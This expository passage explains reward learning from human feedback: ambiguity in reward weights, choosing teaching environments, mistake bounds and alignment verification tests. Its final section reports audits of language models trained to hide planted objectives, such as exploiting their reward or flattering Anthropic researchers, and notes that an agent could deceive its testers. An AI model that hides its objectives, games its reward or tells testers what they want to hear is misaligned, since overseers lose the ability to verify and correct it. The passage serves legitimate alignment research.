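More feedback in the original levels would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Larian and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. In their model, every piece of feedback compares trajectories that are possible in the environment, so it depends only on the differences between their features. Suppose that for some direction u in the space of weights,

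u · (Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) = 0

for every pair of trajectories ξ and ξ′ in one environment. The weights w and w + εu then give exactly the same reward differences there, whatever the number ε. If a second environment contains a pair of trajectories for which the product is not zero, a large enough ε with the right sign reverses the ranking of that pair. No amount of feedback in the first environment can rule out the resulting objective.

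The cup example has such a direction, u = (0, 3, 4), because the laptop and length totals always change together on the first table. Subtracting a quarter of u from the owner's weights of −1, −2 and −1 gives −1, −2.75 and −2.

| Choice | Gain in reward under the owner's weights | Gain under the altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low path instead of high | 4 | 4 |
| Detour instead of straight, first table | 5 | 5 |
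| Detour instead of straight, second table | 1 | −3 |

On the first table, the two objectives agree on which trajectory is better and by how much. If the four trajectories are the only options, even perfectly accurate ratings can't distinguish between the objectives. On the second table, an agent with the altered weights would carry the coffee over the laptop.

The theorem guarantees only that the wrong objective misranks some pair of trajectories in the second environment, and both could be bad trajectories that the agent would never choose.

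It also doesn't cover every objective that goes uncorrected. For the agent with a laptop weight of −1 and the other two weights right, the detour on the first table is better by 1, whereas for the owner it is better by 5. An exact rating could reveal this difference, but a correction shows only which trajectory is better, and the two objectives agree on that. Corrections can therefore miss a divergence even when the environment tests all the relevant features.

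Larian and colleagues also studied how much an environment's layout matters. They generated 200 gridworlds, each with six cells and two features, and calculated which objectives fitted all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others left a much larger region. The calculation used only demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much ambiguity would remain after unlimited feedback of every kind.

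### Choosing environments to teach in

If one environment is not enough, a teacher has to decide which others to use. Larian and colleagues' method first lists every inequality that feedback in any of the training environments could provide. It picks the environment that covers the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until every inequality is covered. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments the same way.

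They tested the method on 50 gridworlds and 50 worlds with lava, holding out ten of each for testing, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. For comparison, they gave another agent the same number of pieces of feedback, drawn at random from the training environments. With chosen feedback, the agent had no regret in the held-out gridworlds and almost none in the held-out lava worlds, whichever of the four types of feedback it learned from. With random feedback, some regret remained in every case. The table shows how many environments each approach used on average.

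| Feedback | Gridworlds, chosen | Gridworlds, random | Lava worlds, chosen | Lava worlds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random feedback came from slightly more environments and still worked less well, so the number of environments can't explain the difference. Larian and colleagues emphasise the choice of environments, but their method also chose the feedback within each one. The comparison picked both at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much each choice contributed.

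The agents also seem to have received little feedback. With 40 environments, it takes five or six random draws to reach about five different ones, and about 19 to reach 15. The agents with random feedback therefore probably learned from between 5 and 19 pieces, and might have caught up if given more.

Emergency stops usually reveal the least, but in the lava worlds they did better than comparisons when the feedback was random. Touching lava was by far the worst thing an agent could do, and the stops tended to come just before it happened. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons revealed nothing about it. Stops lost this advantage when the feedback was chosen rather than random. In one set of 50 lava worlds, chosen stops left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none.

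The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the intended weights and how every training environment worked. A person may know what they want without being able to list every inequality that follows from it, so they would need another way to find the revealing situations.

### Correcting the agent when it surprises someone

A person who can't choose the environments may still encounter new ones as the agent's tasks change. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that does a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has a hidden reward that stays the same in every task, for things like courtesy to other drivers. The agent proposes a way of doing each task. If the proposal falls short of the best possible one by more than ε, it surprises the person, who then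 shows the agent what they would have done. Otherwise, the agent gets no feedback.

The agent keeps track of the possible weights with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and plans as if the weights at its centre were correct. Each surprise shows that the central weights ranked the agent's plan too highly, which excludes at least half of the ellipsoid. The agent then replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest. With d weights, every surprise multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because no surprise ever excludes weights that are very close to the true ones. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the features are suitably scaled, the total number of surprises is at most

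2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For ε = 0.1, this allows 101 surprises with three weights and 1,064 with ten. These are worst-case figures, but Amin and colleagues prove that if the tasks come in the worst possible order, the number of mistakes any method makes grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε).

The limit holds however many tasks there are, but it doesn't restrict when the surprises come or how bad they are. If every task takes place on the first table, the agent with a laptop weight of −1 never surprises its owner and never learns anything. The first surprise may come years later, when someone rearranges the furniture. A few drops of coffee on the table and a ruined laptop would each count as one surprise.

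An agent that can choose its own tasks learns much faster. It needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The proof uses an environment where one can either stay in each state or leave for a neutral place. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees where the person would stay, which halves the range of possible hidden rewards in every state at once. If these rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01.

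The agent in this proof can set up whatever situation it needs. Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that can choose the known rewards but is limited to one environment. If some direction of the weights contributes equally to every policy, the agent may never learn the weights along that direction. Larian and colleagues later described the same obstacle for feedback in a single environment.

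The mistake bound assumes that the agent knows the relevant features and how each environment works, and that the person demonstrates perfectly and notices every shortfall greater than ε. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a matter of taste, but less so for damage that the person discovers later.

They also analyse a version closer to ordinary corrections. The person watches the agent's individual actions and, when one is clearly wrong, takes over from the state where the agent made the mistake. A demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state, and would then give the agent no information about it. Because a single trajectory depends partly on chance, the agent combines a batch of these corrections before each update, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

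### Testing the agent instead of waiting

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a short test, like a driving test, that shows whether an agent's objective is acceptable. The tester doesn't need to find out exactly what the objective is. For each state, the test compares every best action a, according to the human's objective, with every worse action b. The agent's weights w′ must satisfy

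w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

where Φ(a) stands for the expected feature totals after taking action a and then following the human's best policy. If all these inequalities hold, whatever is best according to the agent is also best according to the human. The inequalities are strict, so an agent that gives everything a reward of zero fails.

Most of the inequalities are usually redundant, so the test can be short. In one gridworld, the human wants the agent to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. It is enough to ask two questions, whether the agent would rather finish than wander over more land and whether it would rather cross land than water.

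For the cup on the second table, two questions would also be enough if the length weight is known to be −1. The tester asks whether the agent prefers the low path to the high one, and the detour to the straight path. The agent with a laptop weight of −1 fails the second question. An agent with a laptop weight of −3 passes both, but on other tables it would take longer detours than the owner wants. Passing the test therefore guarantees good behaviour only in the environments the test was designed for.

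Brown and colleagues prove that, in principle, two specially built environments are enough to verify an agent in all environments with the same states and intended objective, to within any chosen tolerance ε. The proof relies on the fact that the agent never loses more than ε if the learned and intended rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, for example, the rewards may differ by up to 0.05. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it, which is not possible with a real robot.

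The researchers also tried a more practical version in a driving simulator, where the tester could not write down the intended objective. A program asked a simulated person to compare trajectories, then turned the answers into a test. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot study that used comparisons from real people, accuracy was 72%.

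Watching the agent act gives weaker evidence than knowing its preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify an arbitrary agent exactly, because an agent that sometimes acts badly may happen to act well every time it is observed. An agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 actions. Asking about preferences avoids this problem only if the agent answers according to the objective that guides its actions, since it could otherwise pass by telling its tester what they wanted to hear.

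### Audits for planted objectives

Audits of language models address this possibility by planting a hidden objective or behaviour in a model, training the model not to reveal it, and checking whether auditors can find it. In an audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. When it could only chat with a model, the investigator included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models and made the results worse for others. One hidden behaviour was to give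 only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, but it usually succeeded when it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. Access to the training data would probably help too, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains the model slightly further on a small fixed dataset. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours without the auditors needing to know what triggered them, though the paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to future work. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than objectives that a model picks up by accident, since they come from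 narrow training on a single theme.
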